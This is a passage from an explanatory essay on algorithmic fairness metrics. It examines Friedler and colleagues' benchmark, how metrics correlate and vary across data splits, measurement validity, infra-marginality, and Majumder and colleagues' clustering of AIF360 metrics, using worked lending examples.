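The baselines are support vector machines, decision trees, Gaussian naive Bayes and logistic regression, with no fairness adjustment.

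All four interventions try to make decisions less dependent on group membership, which pushes selection rates together, and none aims at equal error rates. In *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021), Islam, Fariha and colleagues tested 18 variants of such methods and noted that Friedler and colleagues had also left out post-processing, which changes the decisions of a finished model. Friedler and colleagues' evidence about metrics therefore comes from models with either no fairness intervention or one that pushes selection rates together.

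Each algorithm ran on ten random splits of each dataset, with two-thirds of the people for training and one-third for testing. The Ricci test set has about 39 people, so a single mistake changes accuracy by more than two percentage points.

Even the way the data was coded affected the results. Some algorithms accept only two groups, so the benchmark keeps two versions of each dataset, one that records race as, for example, "white" or "not white" and one with separate categories. When the final model was a support vector machine, Feldman and colleagues' method was consistently more accurate with the two-group version. The fairness of its decisions changed less than its accuracy did.

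### A scale on which 1 means fair

Friedler and colleagues wanted 1 to mean perfect fairness on every metric, as it does for DI (the ratio of the groups' selection rates) and CV (the rescaled difference between those rates). For rates that depend on the outcome, they list three ways to combine the groups' values into one number: the mean across groups, the ratio to the advantaged group's value, and 1 minus the difference. The table applies all three to the lender from the worked example, with group A as the advantaged group.

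| Friedler et al.'s name | Usual name | Mean of A and B | B divided by A | 1 − (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI and CV | Selection rate | not used | 0.76 (DI) | 0.88 (CV) |
| s-Accuracy | Accuracy | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| s-TPR | True positive rate | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| s-TNR | True negative rate | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| s-BCR | Average of the two rates above | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| s-Calibration+ | Precision | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
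| s-Calibration− | False omission rate | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.90 |

The means don't fit the scale. The lender's true positive rates are equal, yet their mean is 0.80, and it could reach 1 only if the lender approved every applicant in both groups who would repay. For the false omission rate, a higher mean is worse.

A mean also tracks how accurate the model is and doesn't measure inequality between groups. If one model has true positive rates of 0.9 and 0.5 and another has 0.7 in both groups, the mean is 0.7 for both models, but the ratio is 0.56 for the first and 1 for the second. A third model with rates of 0.95 and 0.75 has the highest mean, 0.85, although it treats the groups less equally than the second.

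### Which metrics moved together

For the correlation analysis, Friedler and colleagues used two dataset-algorithm pairs. For each pair, they ran the algorithm on ten splits of the dataset with various parameter settings, computed the metrics for every run, and correlated each metric with every other.

Friedler et al. calculated the correlations with the Stahel-Donoho estimator. It measures how far each point lies from the median in many directions, relative to the typical distance in each direction. Points that lie far out in any direction get less weight in the correlation. This is sensible when some parameter settings produce odd models. But a run in which two metrics diverge also lies away from the main trend, so the estimator may give it less weight too. The resulting correlation describes how the metrics usually behave and could hide occasional sharp disagreements.

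The metrics fell into two main clusters. DI and CV moved together, as expected, since both are calculated from the same two selection rates. The metrics based on accuracy within each group also moved together, which surprised Friedler and colleagues. They concluded that it hardly matters which of these a researcher uses.

Part of that agreement also follows from the definitions. With b as the base rate,

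accuracy = b × true positive rate + (1 − b) × true negative rate

and s-BCR is the simple average of the same two rates. So four of the metrics rest on only two quantities. Those two can move in opposite directions, because a lender who lowers its threshold approves more people who would repay and also more who would default.

The exception was the false omission rate, which followed DI and CV much more closely than it followed the other metrics that depend on the outcome, possibly because its denominator is the number of people refused, which changes whenever the selection rate does. Suppose the lender equalises selection rates by approving 44 people from each group. It refuses six more people from group A, four of whom would have repaid, and approves six more from group B, two of whom repay. The gap in selection rates falls from 0.12 to 0, while the gap in false omission rates grows from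 0.10 to 0.18. If many models differ in this way, the two gaps will have a strong negative correlation.

Friedler and colleagues also found that overall accuracy was correlated with the group-conditioned metrics. They inferred that arguments about a fairness-accuracy trade-off apply mainly to selection-rate metrics. The strength of this inference depends on which form of the metrics they correlated, which their discussion doesn't specify. If they used the mean across groups, the correlation nearly follows from the definitions. The overall true positive rate is a weighted average of the groups' rates, so it will track their simple mean whether the gap between groups is large or small. The second group of metrics would then be a set of accuracy measures, and the correlations would not show whether gaps in true positive rates and gaps in false positive rates move together.

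The same ambiguity affects their illustration of the impossibility theorems. They plotted the true positive rate against the false omission rate for every algorithm on the Adult data and described a clear trade-off, with different algorithms at different points along the line. Compare the original lender with the variant from earlier that refuses five more members of group B who would have repaid:

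| Model | Mean true positive rate | Mean false omission rate | True positive rate, 1 − (A − B) | False omission rate, 1 − (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original lender | 0.80 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Stricter with group B | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.96 |

In a plot of either pair of columns, one value falls as the other rises. In the difference columns this is a real trade-off, because the stricter lender is less fair on true positive rates but fairer on false omission rates. The columns of means show no trade-off, because the stricter lender is worse on both measures. It approves a smaller share of the people who would repay, and a larger share of the people it refuses would have repaid.

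Friedler and colleagues repeat in the abstract of their 2019 conference version that many of the metrics correlate strongly. They add that the fairness algorithms are sensitive to different forms of preprocessing and to how the data is split. The benchmark is public, so other researchers can check the correlations. Running it saves the metrics for each dataset to a results folder, according to the software package's PyPI page, *Fairness-aware machine learning*. Redrawing the figures is a separate step, which the page describes as "messy right now". The code repository was last updated in December 2022, according to its Ecosyste.ms record, *fairness-comparison*.

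### Results that change with the split

No algorithm was both fairer and more accurate than the others on every dataset. The ranking also depended on the sensitive attribute. On the Adult data, the fairness algorithms generally achieved a higher disparate impact ratio for race than for sex, and the ratio fell in between when they handled both at once.

The same algorithm's results could also vary considerably from one random split to the next. On the Adult data, Zafar and colleagues' method seemed to offer the best balance of fairness and accuracy for sex, but its disparate impact ratio varied so much that Friedler and colleagues hesitated to recommend it. Huang and Vishnoi (2019) report in *Stable and Fair Classification* that the standard deviation of the selection-rate metric over ten splits was 4.1 percentage points for this method with sex as the attribute, and 2.4 points for Kamishima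 and colleagues' method with race.

Variation of that size can change whether a method passes a fairness cut-off. Suppose a method's disparate impact ratio averages 0.84 with a standard deviation of 0.041. If the values are roughly normally distributed, about one split in six gives a ratio below the conventional cut-off of 0.8. A researcher who reports a single split could therefore honestly report that the method passes or that it fails.

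Huang and Vishnoi also proposed a remedy, which is to add a penalty on the complexity of the model while keeping the fairness constraint. They proved that replacing one person in the training data then changes the model's loss on any individual by at most

σ²κ² / (λN)

where N is the number of people in the training data, λ is the weight of the penalty, σ describes how steeply the loss responds to the model's output, and κ bounds the size of the inputs. Doubling the training data or the penalty halves the bound, although a heavier penalty can cost accuracy. For Zafar and colleagues' method on the Adult data, the penalty cut the standard deviation from 4.1 points to about 1. The number of people in the test set who got different decisions from models trained on two random training sets fell from 70 to 25. Across their experiments accuracy dropped by at most 1.5%.

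A stable fairness score can still conceal unstable decisions about individuals. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 101 random forests on resampled versions of the COMPAS training data and compared their predictions for the same defendants. They defined self-consistency as the probability that two of the models agree about a person. If B₀ of the B models predict no new arrest and B₁ predict one, it equals

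1 − 2B₀B₁ / [B(B − 1)]

The measure is 1 when all the models agree and about 0.5 when they split evenly. About half of the defendants had a value below 0.7, which means at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter, the value was about 0.5, so the prediction depended almost entirely on which model was used. Yet the average gaps in error rates between racial groups were fairly small. On an older version of the Adult data, most people had values above 0.9, but predictions were more arbitrary for men than for women.

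Cooper and colleagues concluded that, once researchers account for this arbitrariness, most of the standard benchmarks are close to fair before anyone applies a fairness algorithm. That weakens the usual demonstration of such an algorithm, in which an unfair baseline model becomes fairer.

In deep learning, the results can change even when the data stay the same. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) describes earlier work by Sellam and colleagues, who trained 25 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in the random seed. Fairness varied so much between the copies that the researchers questioned the value of common mitigation methods.

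Islam and colleagues, by contrast, report that most of the methods they tested varied little between training sets, with a few outliers. The two findings may be compatible, since "little" has no agreed meaning. A standard deviation of four points matters a great deal to a bank that will use one model and has to clear a cut-off, but less to a researcher who averages ten runs to compare methods whose scores are 20 points apart.

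The instability also limits what the correlations can show. When a single algorithm is run at a single setting, the metrics vary only because the split does. A correlation across such runs shows whether two metrics change together when the split changes, but someone choosing between two algorithms needs to know whether the metrics rank algorithms in the same order. Ten runs are also too few for a precise estimate. A Pearson correlation of 0.8 across ten independent runs has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.34 to 0.95. Friedler and colleagues had more than ten runs because they also varied the settings, but runs on the same split are not independent.

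### The argument for a short list

Friedler and colleagues concluded that researchers should introduce a new metric only if it "behaves fundamentally differently from existing metrics". They recommended a minimal working set of error rates for each group plus either DI or CV.

The best argument for admitting only metrics that behave differently is that it would make papers comparable. If one team reports DI and another reports the ratio of false negatives to false positives, a reader can't tell whose method works better, even when both used the Adult data. A short common list would fix that. Two later comparisons nearly follow this rule. *Metrics and methods for a systematic comparison of fairness-aware machine learning algorithms* (Jones, Hickey and colleagues, 2020) used DI and the gap in true positive rates to compare 28 ways of building a model. Islam and colleagues cited Friedler and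 colleagues for the claim that many metrics are redundant, and chose five of 34 notions of fairness, including DI and the gaps in true positive and true negative rates.

Even if researchers agree on a list of metrics, they can still calculate the same metric differently. For disparate impact (DI), Jones and colleagues divide the smaller selection rate by the larger, so their DI never exceeds 1. Friedler and colleagues always divide the disadvantaged group's rate by the advantaged group's. If a model selects 50% of the disadvantaged group and 40% of the advantaged group, its DI is 0.80 by Jones and colleagues' method and 1.25 by Friedler and colleagues'.

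A short list also saves work. With 28 models, seven datasets and the 45 metrics in IBM's toolkit, a full set of results would contain 8,820 numbers. With three metrics it would contain 588, which a careful reader could get through. Developers benefit too, because each extra target complicates training.

A long list of metrics also lets authors pick the one that makes their method look best. Suppose a method has no effect, but each metric has a 5% chance of showing a significant improvement by luck. With 20 independent metrics, the chance that at least one improves is 64%, compared with 14% for three. This is a reason for everyone to report the same list, but a weaker reason to choose that list by correlation. Metrics that rise and fall together give authors little to choose from, because luck that improves one tends to improve the rest. Authors have more to choose from when metrics disagree,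 and the rule keeps those metrics.

The rule also requires whoever proposes a new metric to show that it behaves differently, and the benchmark makes this easy to test. A researcher can add the metric to the code as a single new object, and the software will compute it for every existing algorithm. Majumder and colleagues later turned the idea into a procedure that sorts metrics into clusters and keeps one from each.

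### How far the evidence supports the rule

The study used five datasets and eight algorithms, but the published correlations cover only two of the 40 possible dataset-algorithm pairs. The discussion gives no coefficients, so a reader of the text can't tell whether "strongly correlate" means 0.7 or 0.99. Jones and colleagues pointed out that Friedler and colleagues didn't vary the decision threshold systematically. Lowering the threshold raises selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates together, so metrics could correlate quite differently across models with different thresholds than across models with different training data.

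"Fundamentally differently" also needs a number. If two metrics are jointly normal across models with correlation r, they rank a randomly chosen pair of models in opposite orders with probability arccos(r) / π:

| Correlation | Pairs of models ranked in opposite orders |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 33% |
| 0.80 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 14% |
| 0.95 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 5% |

Two metrics with a correlation of 0.9, which most researchers would call strong, would still rank a pair of models in opposite orders about one time in seven. That may be acceptable in a survey of algorithms, but it is harder to accept when a court is choosing a risk-assessment tool.

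It is also unclear what kind of difference counts. Jones and colleagues introduced a metric called fair efficiency, which averages a fairness metric over every threshold and every strength of intervention, does the same for a performance metric such as accuracy, and takes the harmonic mean. If the averages are 0.6 for fairness and 0.8 for performance, fair efficiency is 0.69. It contains no new idea about what groups are owed, but it could easily rank methods differently from DI at a single threshold. Self-consistency has a better claim to be fundamentally different. It ignores the true outcome, and on the COMPAS data it revealed a problem that was not apparent from the error rates, which differed little between groups.

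Friedler and colleagues left out individual fairness because they knew of no available code that optimised for it. Islam and colleagues' shortlist includes one individual metric and one causal metric, which estimates how much the sensitive attribute itself changes the decision. Friedler and colleagues' correlations covered neither kind. Islam and colleagues also found that methods improved the metric they targeted but had generally unpredictable effects on the others. This finding is in tension with the claim, which they repeat, that many metrics are highly redundant.

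The most serious omission from the minimal set is precision. The set includes the error rates that ProPublica based its case against COMPAS on, but not the predictive parity that Northpointe based its defence on. The precision gap can't be inferred from the other scores either. The original lender has no gap in either error rate, a DI of 0.76 and a precision gap of 0.17. Suppose another lender approves no defaulters and 80% of the people who would repay in each group, with base rates of 0.50 and 0.38. It has the same error-rate gaps and DI, but its precision is 1 in both groups.

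The omission does no harm if authors publish each group's rates instead of only the gaps. From the selection rate and the two error rates, a reader can work out the base rate, provided the true and false positive rates differ:

b = (selection rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

For the original lender's group B this gives (0.38 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.30. Precision is then 0.30 × 0.80 / 0.38 = 0.63, as in the first table. If a paper reports the four cells of the confusion matrix for each group, readers can skip this step and compute any of the benchmark's group metrics in whichever form they prefer. The authors then don't have to decide in advance which metrics are redundant.

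## The case for judging a metric by what it measures

Pluralists keep a metric because somebody holds the view behind it, and Friedler and colleagues would add a new one only if it isn't strongly correlated with the others. Neither condition shows that the metric measures unfairness. A random number drawn for each model would pass the correlation test, because it would be uncorrelated with every existing metric. Other researchers therefore check whether a metric measures what it is supposed to measure.

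### Measuring something nobody can observe

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought this approach from the social sciences. A construct is an abstract quantity that nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness, a defendant's risk of reoffending or the fairness of a decision system. Researchers infer it from what they can observe, and the inference rests on assumptions. COMPAS, for example, estimates the risk of reoffending from official records and interviews, on the assumption that a new arrest means a new crime.

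A measurement should be reliable, meaning that repeating it gives a similar result. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A measurement should also be valid, meaning that it captures the construct. Two of the seven aspects of validity they describe depend on correlations:

- **Convergent validity:** the measure correlates with other measures of the same construct that researchers have already validated. A model that scored teachers by changes in their students' test results gave Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, a low score, although her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents all rated her highly. Disagreements like this count against the model.
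- **Discriminant validity:** the measure doesn't pick up some other construct by accident. Some US health-care models used the cost of a patient's care to measure how much care the patient needed. Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18% of the patients one model picked for extra help were Black. Black patients with the same needs had run up lower costs because they had less access to care, so the model was partly measuring access.

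Fairness metrics can fail in the same way. Fairlearn's guide describes a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, where men had a higher overall acceptance rate than women. Of 85 departments, only four showed bias against women and six showed bias against men. Women applied more often to the competitive departments, so the overall gap partly measured where people applied.

### What the correlation rule omits

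Friedler and colleagues' rule resembles a test of discriminant validity, because in both, a high correlation is a warning that a new metric may only measure what an existing one already does. But a test of discriminant validity starts by naming the two constructs, and the rule omits this step, which makes a correlation of 0.95 hard to interpret. If both metrics are meant to measure the same idea of fairness, the correlation is evidence of convergent validity. If one is meant to measure access to loans and the other the accuracy of decisions, either one of them is measuring the wrong thing or the sample of models is too narrow to tell them apart.

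Jacobs and Wallach quote Quinn and colleagues' point that people distrust a new measure that differs from an established one, but a new measure that matches it exactly is probably unnecessary. They conclude that a new measure of an established construct should differ only slightly from existing ones, and that its designers should justify the differences. This is nearly the opposite of requiring a new measure to behave "fundamentally differently". The two pieces of advice are compatible only if the second applies to measures of new constructs.

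Agreement between metrics is also weak evidence when nobody has validated any of them. COMPAS scores would probably correlate with the scores of other tools that count arrests as crimes, and all those tools would share the same error. Fairness metrics computed on the COMPAS data have the same problem, because every error rate and precision figure depends on the same arrest records.

Fairness is harder to validate than height or income because people disagree about what it is. Like pluralists, Jacobs and Wallach therefore read the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe as a disagreement about values. They also demand that anyone who proposes a metric state which understanding of fairness it is meant to capture, which pluralists don't always demand. Some designers have done this. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020), which introduced a measure of the gender bias that ranking algorithms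 convey, defines the construct using research in social psychology and discusses convergent and discriminant validity.

### When groups have different risks

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that the standard group metrics are poor measures of discrimination however well they agree. They usually prefer a threshold rule: estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, then hold everyone to the same threshold. Suppose a lender gains G from a repaid loan and loses L on a default. A loan to someone who will repay with probability p is worth making if pG is at least (1 − p)L, which means

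p ≥ L / (G + L)

If G and L are equal, the threshold is 50%. Suppose the lender knows every applicant's true probability of repaying, which is always 90%, 50% or 10%. The lender approves everyone at 50% or above.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a 90% chance of repaying | 30 | 10 |
| Applicants with a 50% chance | 40 | 30 |
| Applicants with a 10% chance | 30 | 60 |
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.30 |
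| Selection rate | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| True positive rate | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.60 |

This lender treats any two applicants identically if they have the same chance of repaying, yet it has a gap on all four metrics. To bring both selection rates to 0.40, it would have to refuse 30 of the 40 people in group A with a 50% chance of repaying while still approving everyone in group B with the same chance.

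Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Discrimination shows up at the margin, in how the lender treats people close to the threshold. Error rates and precision are averages that also include people far from the threshold, so they change with the mix of applicants.

The metrics can also miss discrimination. The lender could ignore what it knows about individuals in group B and give all of them the group's average score of 0.30. These scores would be calibrated, since 30% of the group would repay, but the lender would refuse everyone in group B, including the ten people with a 90% chance of repaying. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans based on neighbourhood.

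A false positive rate can improve even when nobody is treated better. Suppose a court detains 100 of the 400 defendants who would not reoffend, a rate of 25%. Police then arrest another 100 low-risk people for minor drug offences, the court releases them all, and none reoffends. The false positive rate drops to 20%, although the same 100 people are still in jail.

Corbett-Davies and Goel found something similar in real data from Broward County. At a detention threshold of 25%, Black defendants had a much higher false positive rate than white defendants. The researchers deliberately made the predictions for Black defendants worse by grouping low-risk and high-risk people together and giving them all the average score. The false positive rates became equal only when the scores for Black defendants were barely better than random.

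Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) added a medical example in an expanded version of the paper. If doctors screen everyone with at least a 1.5% risk of diabetes, they will screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. Screening 75% of each group would require a threshold of 2.2% for Asian Americans and 1% for white Americans. Some Asian Americans with a risk above 1.5% would then go untested, and some white Americans with a risk below 1.5% would have tests they don't need. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that for almost every set of risk distributions, the policy with the best outcomes violates both demographic parity and equal false positive rates. They also note that newly proposed definitions often differ from the old ones but have the same flaws, so a metric could pass Friedler and colleagues' test and still mislead.

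Other researchers have responded with new metrics. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) scores a model by how far its decisions differ from those made by applying a single threshold to the true probabilities. The lender in the table would score a perfect 0. *Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification* (2020) instead aims for parity at every threshold, because a model can have parity at one threshold but not at another.

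### A reply from defenders of group metrics

The threshold rule needs accurate probabilities, but real lenders and courts can estimate them only from recorded outcomes. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge this and say that errors in those records are perhaps the most serious obstacle in the field. Suppose 40% of each of two groups reoffend, but police catch three-quarters of the reoffenders in one group and half in the other. The recorded base rates are then 30% and 20%. A model that predicted every arrest perfectly would show no gap in error rates on these records, but it would flag 10 percentage points more of the heavily policed group for the same conduct. The gap in selection rates would reveal the problem. Faulty records are therefore a reason to use selection-rate metrics, but not error-rate metrics, which depend on the same records.

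Errors in the other data about a person are easier to handle. Mitchell and colleagues point out that credit records can omit informal loans, which immigrant communities have historically used more, so the records understate how reliably some people repay. If the outcome data are accurate, a model can learn to correct for this by taking group membership into account, although the law may forbid doing so.

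The threshold rule also assumes that each kind of error is equally harmful to everyone. Mitchell and colleagues point out that being refused a loan for education would affect an applicant very differently from being refused a similar sum for a holiday home. Better measurement also cannot settle whether the lender should make allowances for group B if past discrimination is the reason fewer of its members can repay. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that policymakers may sometimes want different thresholds for different groups, but think they should choose those thresholds by looking at the consequences rather than by equalising a metric.

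The objection is therefore strongest in cases like diabetes screening, where the outcome is well measured and a mistake mostly harms the person tested. It is much weaker where arrests serve as a proxy for crimes.

### Assumptions about the data

Two years before their benchmark, Friedler and Scheidegger wrote about this dependence on the data with Venkatasubramanian. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) describes a decision as a path through three spaces. The construct space contains people's real qualities, such as a college applicant's perseverance. The observed space contains what somebody has recorded, such as a score on a perseverance survey. The decision space contains the outcomes.

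Each space has a measure of how far apart two people are. The distortion between two spaces is the smallest number ρ for which, for every pair of people p and q,

|distance between p and q in one space − distance between them in the other| ≤ ρ

If two applicants differ by 5 points in real perseverance and by 20 on the survey, the distortion is at least 15. Nobody can calculate it in practice, because nobody can observe the construct space, so designers must assume something about it. The paper describes two assumptions:

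- **"What you see is what you get":** the distortion is small, so the records reflect people's real qualities.
- **"We're all equal":** the groups have nearly the same distribution of real qualities, so a large gap between them in the records comes from bias in how the records arose. On another reading, the groups may really differ, but decision-makers should act as if they didn't, because the causes were outside people's control.

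Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian proved that treating people with similar records similarly is fair if the records accurately reflect people's qualities, and that giving groups similar decisions is non-discriminatory if the groups don't differ in those qualities, an assumption they call "we're all equal". Each method fails when its assumption is false. If the records exaggerate a difference between groups, treating similar records alike carries the exaggeration into the decisions. If the groups do differ, equal decisions give the better-qualified group worse results than its members' qualities warrant.

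In the original worked example, the lender's recorded base rates are 0.50 and 0.30, and its selection rates differ by 0.12. That gap may be harmless if the records are right, but it is evidence of discrimination if the groups are actually equally likely to repay. The lender's decisions and its score are the same either way, so correlating metrics calculated from those records can't show which assumption is true.

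The paper oversimplifies, however, by pairing group methods with "we're all equal." *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) points out that equal calibration is also a group metric, and that it suits someone who trusts the records because it allows different outcomes where base rates differ.

### Five ways to behave differently

Whether two metrics "behave differently" depends on what kind of agreement a user needs.

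| Kind of agreement | Two metrics agree if | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Algebraic identity | They give the same number for every possible model | Someone removing duplicates from a toolkit |
| Correlation | Their values rise and fall together across a set of models | A researcher surveying algorithms |
| Verdict | They put each model on the same side of a cut-off | A regulator |
| Ranking | They put models in the same order from fairest to least fair | A buyer choosing a model |
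| Response to mitigation | A change that improves one improves the other | A developer |

Algebraic identity guarantees the other four as long as the cut-offs match, but correlation guarantees much less. Suppose one analyst measures the gap in selection rates between groups A and B. Another trusts the repayment records and subtracts the gap in base rates, 0.20, from the selection-rate gap, so 0 means the approval gap equals the repayment gap. Both call a model fair if its value is within 0.10 of zero.

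| Model | Selection-rate gap | Verdict | Gap minus 0.20 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal approvals | 0.02 | Fair | −0.18 | Unfair |
| Original lender | 0.12 | Unfair | −0.08 | Fair |
| Close to the records | 0.18 | Unfair | −0.02 | Fair |

The two metrics differ by a constant, so their correlation is exactly 1. But a model counts as fairer the closer its value is to zero, so the metrics lead to opposite conclusions about all three models and rank them in opposite orders. The analysts disagree about whether to trust the records, and the correlation does not reflect that disagreement.

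Two metrics can also produce the same verdicts without being positively correlated. If four models score 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 on one metric and 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 on another, all four pass a cut-off of 0.10 on both, but the correlation is −1. Metrics that rank models identically can still produce different verdicts. The generalized entropy index and the coefficient of variation always rank models in the same order because the coefficient is the square root of twice the index. But a model with an index of 0.02 has a coefficient of 0.20, so it passes a cut-off of 0.10 on the index and fails it on the coefficient.

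Mitigation can separate metrics that had always moved together. Suppose several lenders are identical to the original except that they refuse different numbers of group B applicants who would repay. Each extra refusal widens the selection-rate gap by 1/100 and the gap in true positive rates by 1/30, so the two gaps have a correlation of 1 across these lenders. At five refusals both gaps are about 17 points. A developer then closes the selection-rate gap by approving 17 more people from group B, all of whom would default, which leaves the gap in true positive rates at about 17 points.

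### Comparing metrics by their formal properties

Correlations depend on which models a researcher tests. Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) avoided this in the main analysis of *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* by testing no models. They listed every way to divide 56 people among the eight cells of two groups' confusion matrices, 553,270,671 in total, and calculated six difference metrics for each. They checked how the distribution of each metric changed with the share of positive outcomes and the relative size of the groups.

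The six metrics formed three pairs with matching properties. Negative predictive value, in the last column, is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted.

| Property | Accuracy, selection rate | True positive rate, false positive rate | Precision, negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution whatever the share of positives | No | No | No |
| Same distribution whatever the group sizes | No | Yes, apart from undefined values | No |
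| Always takes many different values | Yes | No | No |
| Always symmetric around zero | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chance of a perfect score stays nearly constant | Yes | No | No |

The pattern matters most when one outcome is rare. If each group contains only one person who would repay, the gap in true positive rates can only be −1, 0 or 1, and it is 0 in half of the possible tables. With 14 such people in each group, the gap is 0 in one table out of 15. A lender could therefore get a perfect score on equal opportunity largely because its test data included so few people who would repay.

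Brzezinski and colleagues checked their results by training six kinds of model on samples of 1,100 people from the Adult data. The gaps in selection rate and accuracy were the most stable as the share of high earners changed. The gap in true positive rates became unstable when high earners were rare, and the gaps in the two predictive values were even less stable. A weakness of the main analysis is that it counts every table as equally likely, including those from models so bad that nobody would use them. The small total of 56 people also exaggerates how often metrics are perfect or undefined.

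Two metrics can have matching properties without being interchangeable. The gaps in accuracy and selection rate have identical distributions, because swapping the false positives and true negatives in every table turns one gap into the other. But the correlation between the two gaps is exactly zero across all the tables in which both groups have members. The original lender, for example, has an accuracy gap of 0 and a selection-rate gap of 0.12.

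Other formal comparisons look for logical relations between metrics. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (Mendez and Kampik, 2026) defines many fairness measures in a common notation and proves which imply which. For example, it defines equity as everyone receiving at least what they need, and strict equity as everyone receiving exactly that, so any distribution that meets strict equity also meets equity, whatever the data. But even the simplest definition leaves a choice about whom to count. Mendez and Kampik calculate that an equal split of Australia's child care subsidy would give about 1,275 Australian dollars a month to each family, or about 896 to each child. Families with several children would get more if the money were split by child.

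## Do the same groups of metrics appear on other data and models?

Friedler and colleagues found two groups of metrics, one built on selection rates and the other on accuracy within each demographic group. They found these groups in only two combinations of dataset and algorithm. If the same groups appear everywhere, researchers can agree on a short list of metrics and reuse it. Otherwise, each bank or court has to find out for itself which metrics are redundant.

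### Seven clusters from 26 metrics

Majumder and colleagues used 30 metrics from IBM's AIF360 toolkit: the 26 that score a model's decisions and four that score the data before training. Their seven datasets were Adult, COMPAS and German credit, plus records of heart disease, bank marketing calls, school grades and survival on the *Titanic*.

They split each dataset into five parts and tested on each part in turn, training on the other four. They did this five times, which gave 25 results per dataset. Each time they trained a plain logistic regression and two models adjusted for fairness. The first adjustment, reweighing, gives training examples different weights depending on their group and outcome. The second, the Meta Fair Classifier, builds a fairness constraint into training.

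They then calculated Spearman's correlation ρ for every pair of metrics and turned it into a dissimilarity, 1 − |ρ|. Hierarchical clustering starts with each metric in a cluster of its own and keeps merging the two closest clusters until only one is left. The distance between two clusters is the average dissimilarity between a member of one and a member of the other. The merges form a tree, and the height at which a researcher cuts the tree fixes the number of clusters. Majumder and colleagues cut it at 0.57 and got seven:

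| Their name for the cluster | Members |
|---|---|
| Confusion-matrix group fairness | Differences in true positive, false positive and false negative rates; ratios of false positive and false negative rates; average odds difference; statistical parity difference; disparate impact ratio |
| Misclassification | Difference and ratio of false omission rates; difference and ratio of overall error rates |
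| Misclassification (a second cluster) | Difference and ratio of false discovery rates |
| Differential fairness | Average absolute odds difference; differential fairness bias amplification |
| Individual fairness | Generalized entropy index; Theil index; coefficient of variation |
| Between-group individual fairness | Six between-group versions of the three indices above |
| Intermediate | Selection rate |

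The false discovery rate is 1 minus precision. The average odds difference is the mean of the gaps in true and false positive rates, and the absolute version averages the absolute values of those gaps. Bias amplification compares the disparity in a model's decisions with the disparity already in the data.

The four dataset metrics fell into three clusters, and only the difference and the ratio of the two groups' base rates were in the same cluster. Majumder and colleagues advise practitioners to decide which type of fairness they want, look it up in the clusters, and test one metric from each cluster they need.

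### What it takes to share a cluster

A cut at 0.57 lets two clusters merge when the average correlation between their members is as low as about 0.43. The weakest actual merge was at a correlation of about 0.51, because the seven clusters stay the same for any cut between 0.49 and 0.64, which puts the last merge at about 0.49. Two metrics correlated that weakly can rank about a third of pairs of models in opposite orders, which is weak grounds for using one in place of the other. A cut that required an average correlation of 0.8 would split at least one of the seven clusters.

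The formula 1 − |ρ| also treats a correlation of −0.9 like one of 0.9. This is sensible for the differences in true positive and false negative rates, which are the same number with the sign reversed and so have a correlation of exactly −1. But it would also group together two metrics that conflict, where a model that is fairer on one is usually less fair on the other. Two metrics in the same cluster are therefore related, but may disagree about which models are fairer.

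Much of the reduction from 26 metrics to seven clusters could have been worked out from the metrics' definitions, without training a model. For example, the difference and the ratio of false discovery rates are computed from the same rates. The eight metrics in the largest cluster all measure gaps in just three rates: the true positive rate, the false positive rate and the selection rate. The experiment's main new findings were that gaps in those three rates moved together, and that the false omission rate moved with overall error instead.

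Majumder and colleagues argue that formulas are a poor guide to how metrics behave. In one of their three examples, selection-rate metrics landed in the same cluster as error-rate metrics even though their formulas look different. Their discussion of this example relies on the incorrect claim that the true positive rate equals 1 minus the false positive rate, when it equals 1 minus the false negative rate. The correct algebra predicts this grouping fairly well.

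Majumder and colleagues also don't explain how they combined the datasets and methods when calculating the correlations. They describe correlating 25 values for each dataset, but they built the clusters from a single 26-by-26 table covering all seven datasets and three methods. If they pooled all the values, two metrics could correlate just because both are high on the *Titanic* data and low on the school grades. A lender choosing between models for the same applicants needs the correlation within one dataset, which could be much weaker.

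### Why the metrics disagreed about which datasets are unfair

Majumder and colleagues also used AIF360's cut-offs to label each metric's result as fair or unfair. A result counts as fair between −0.1 and 0.1 if the metric's ideal value is 0, and between 0.8 and 1.2 if the ideal value is 1. The table counts the "unfair" labels they list for plain logistic regression.

| Dataset | "Unfair" verdicts out of 26 |
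|---|---|
| *Titanic* | 20 |
| Heart disease | 17 |
| Adult | 15 |
| COMPAS | 14 |
| Bank marketing | 13 |
| German credit | 11 |
| School grades | 6 |

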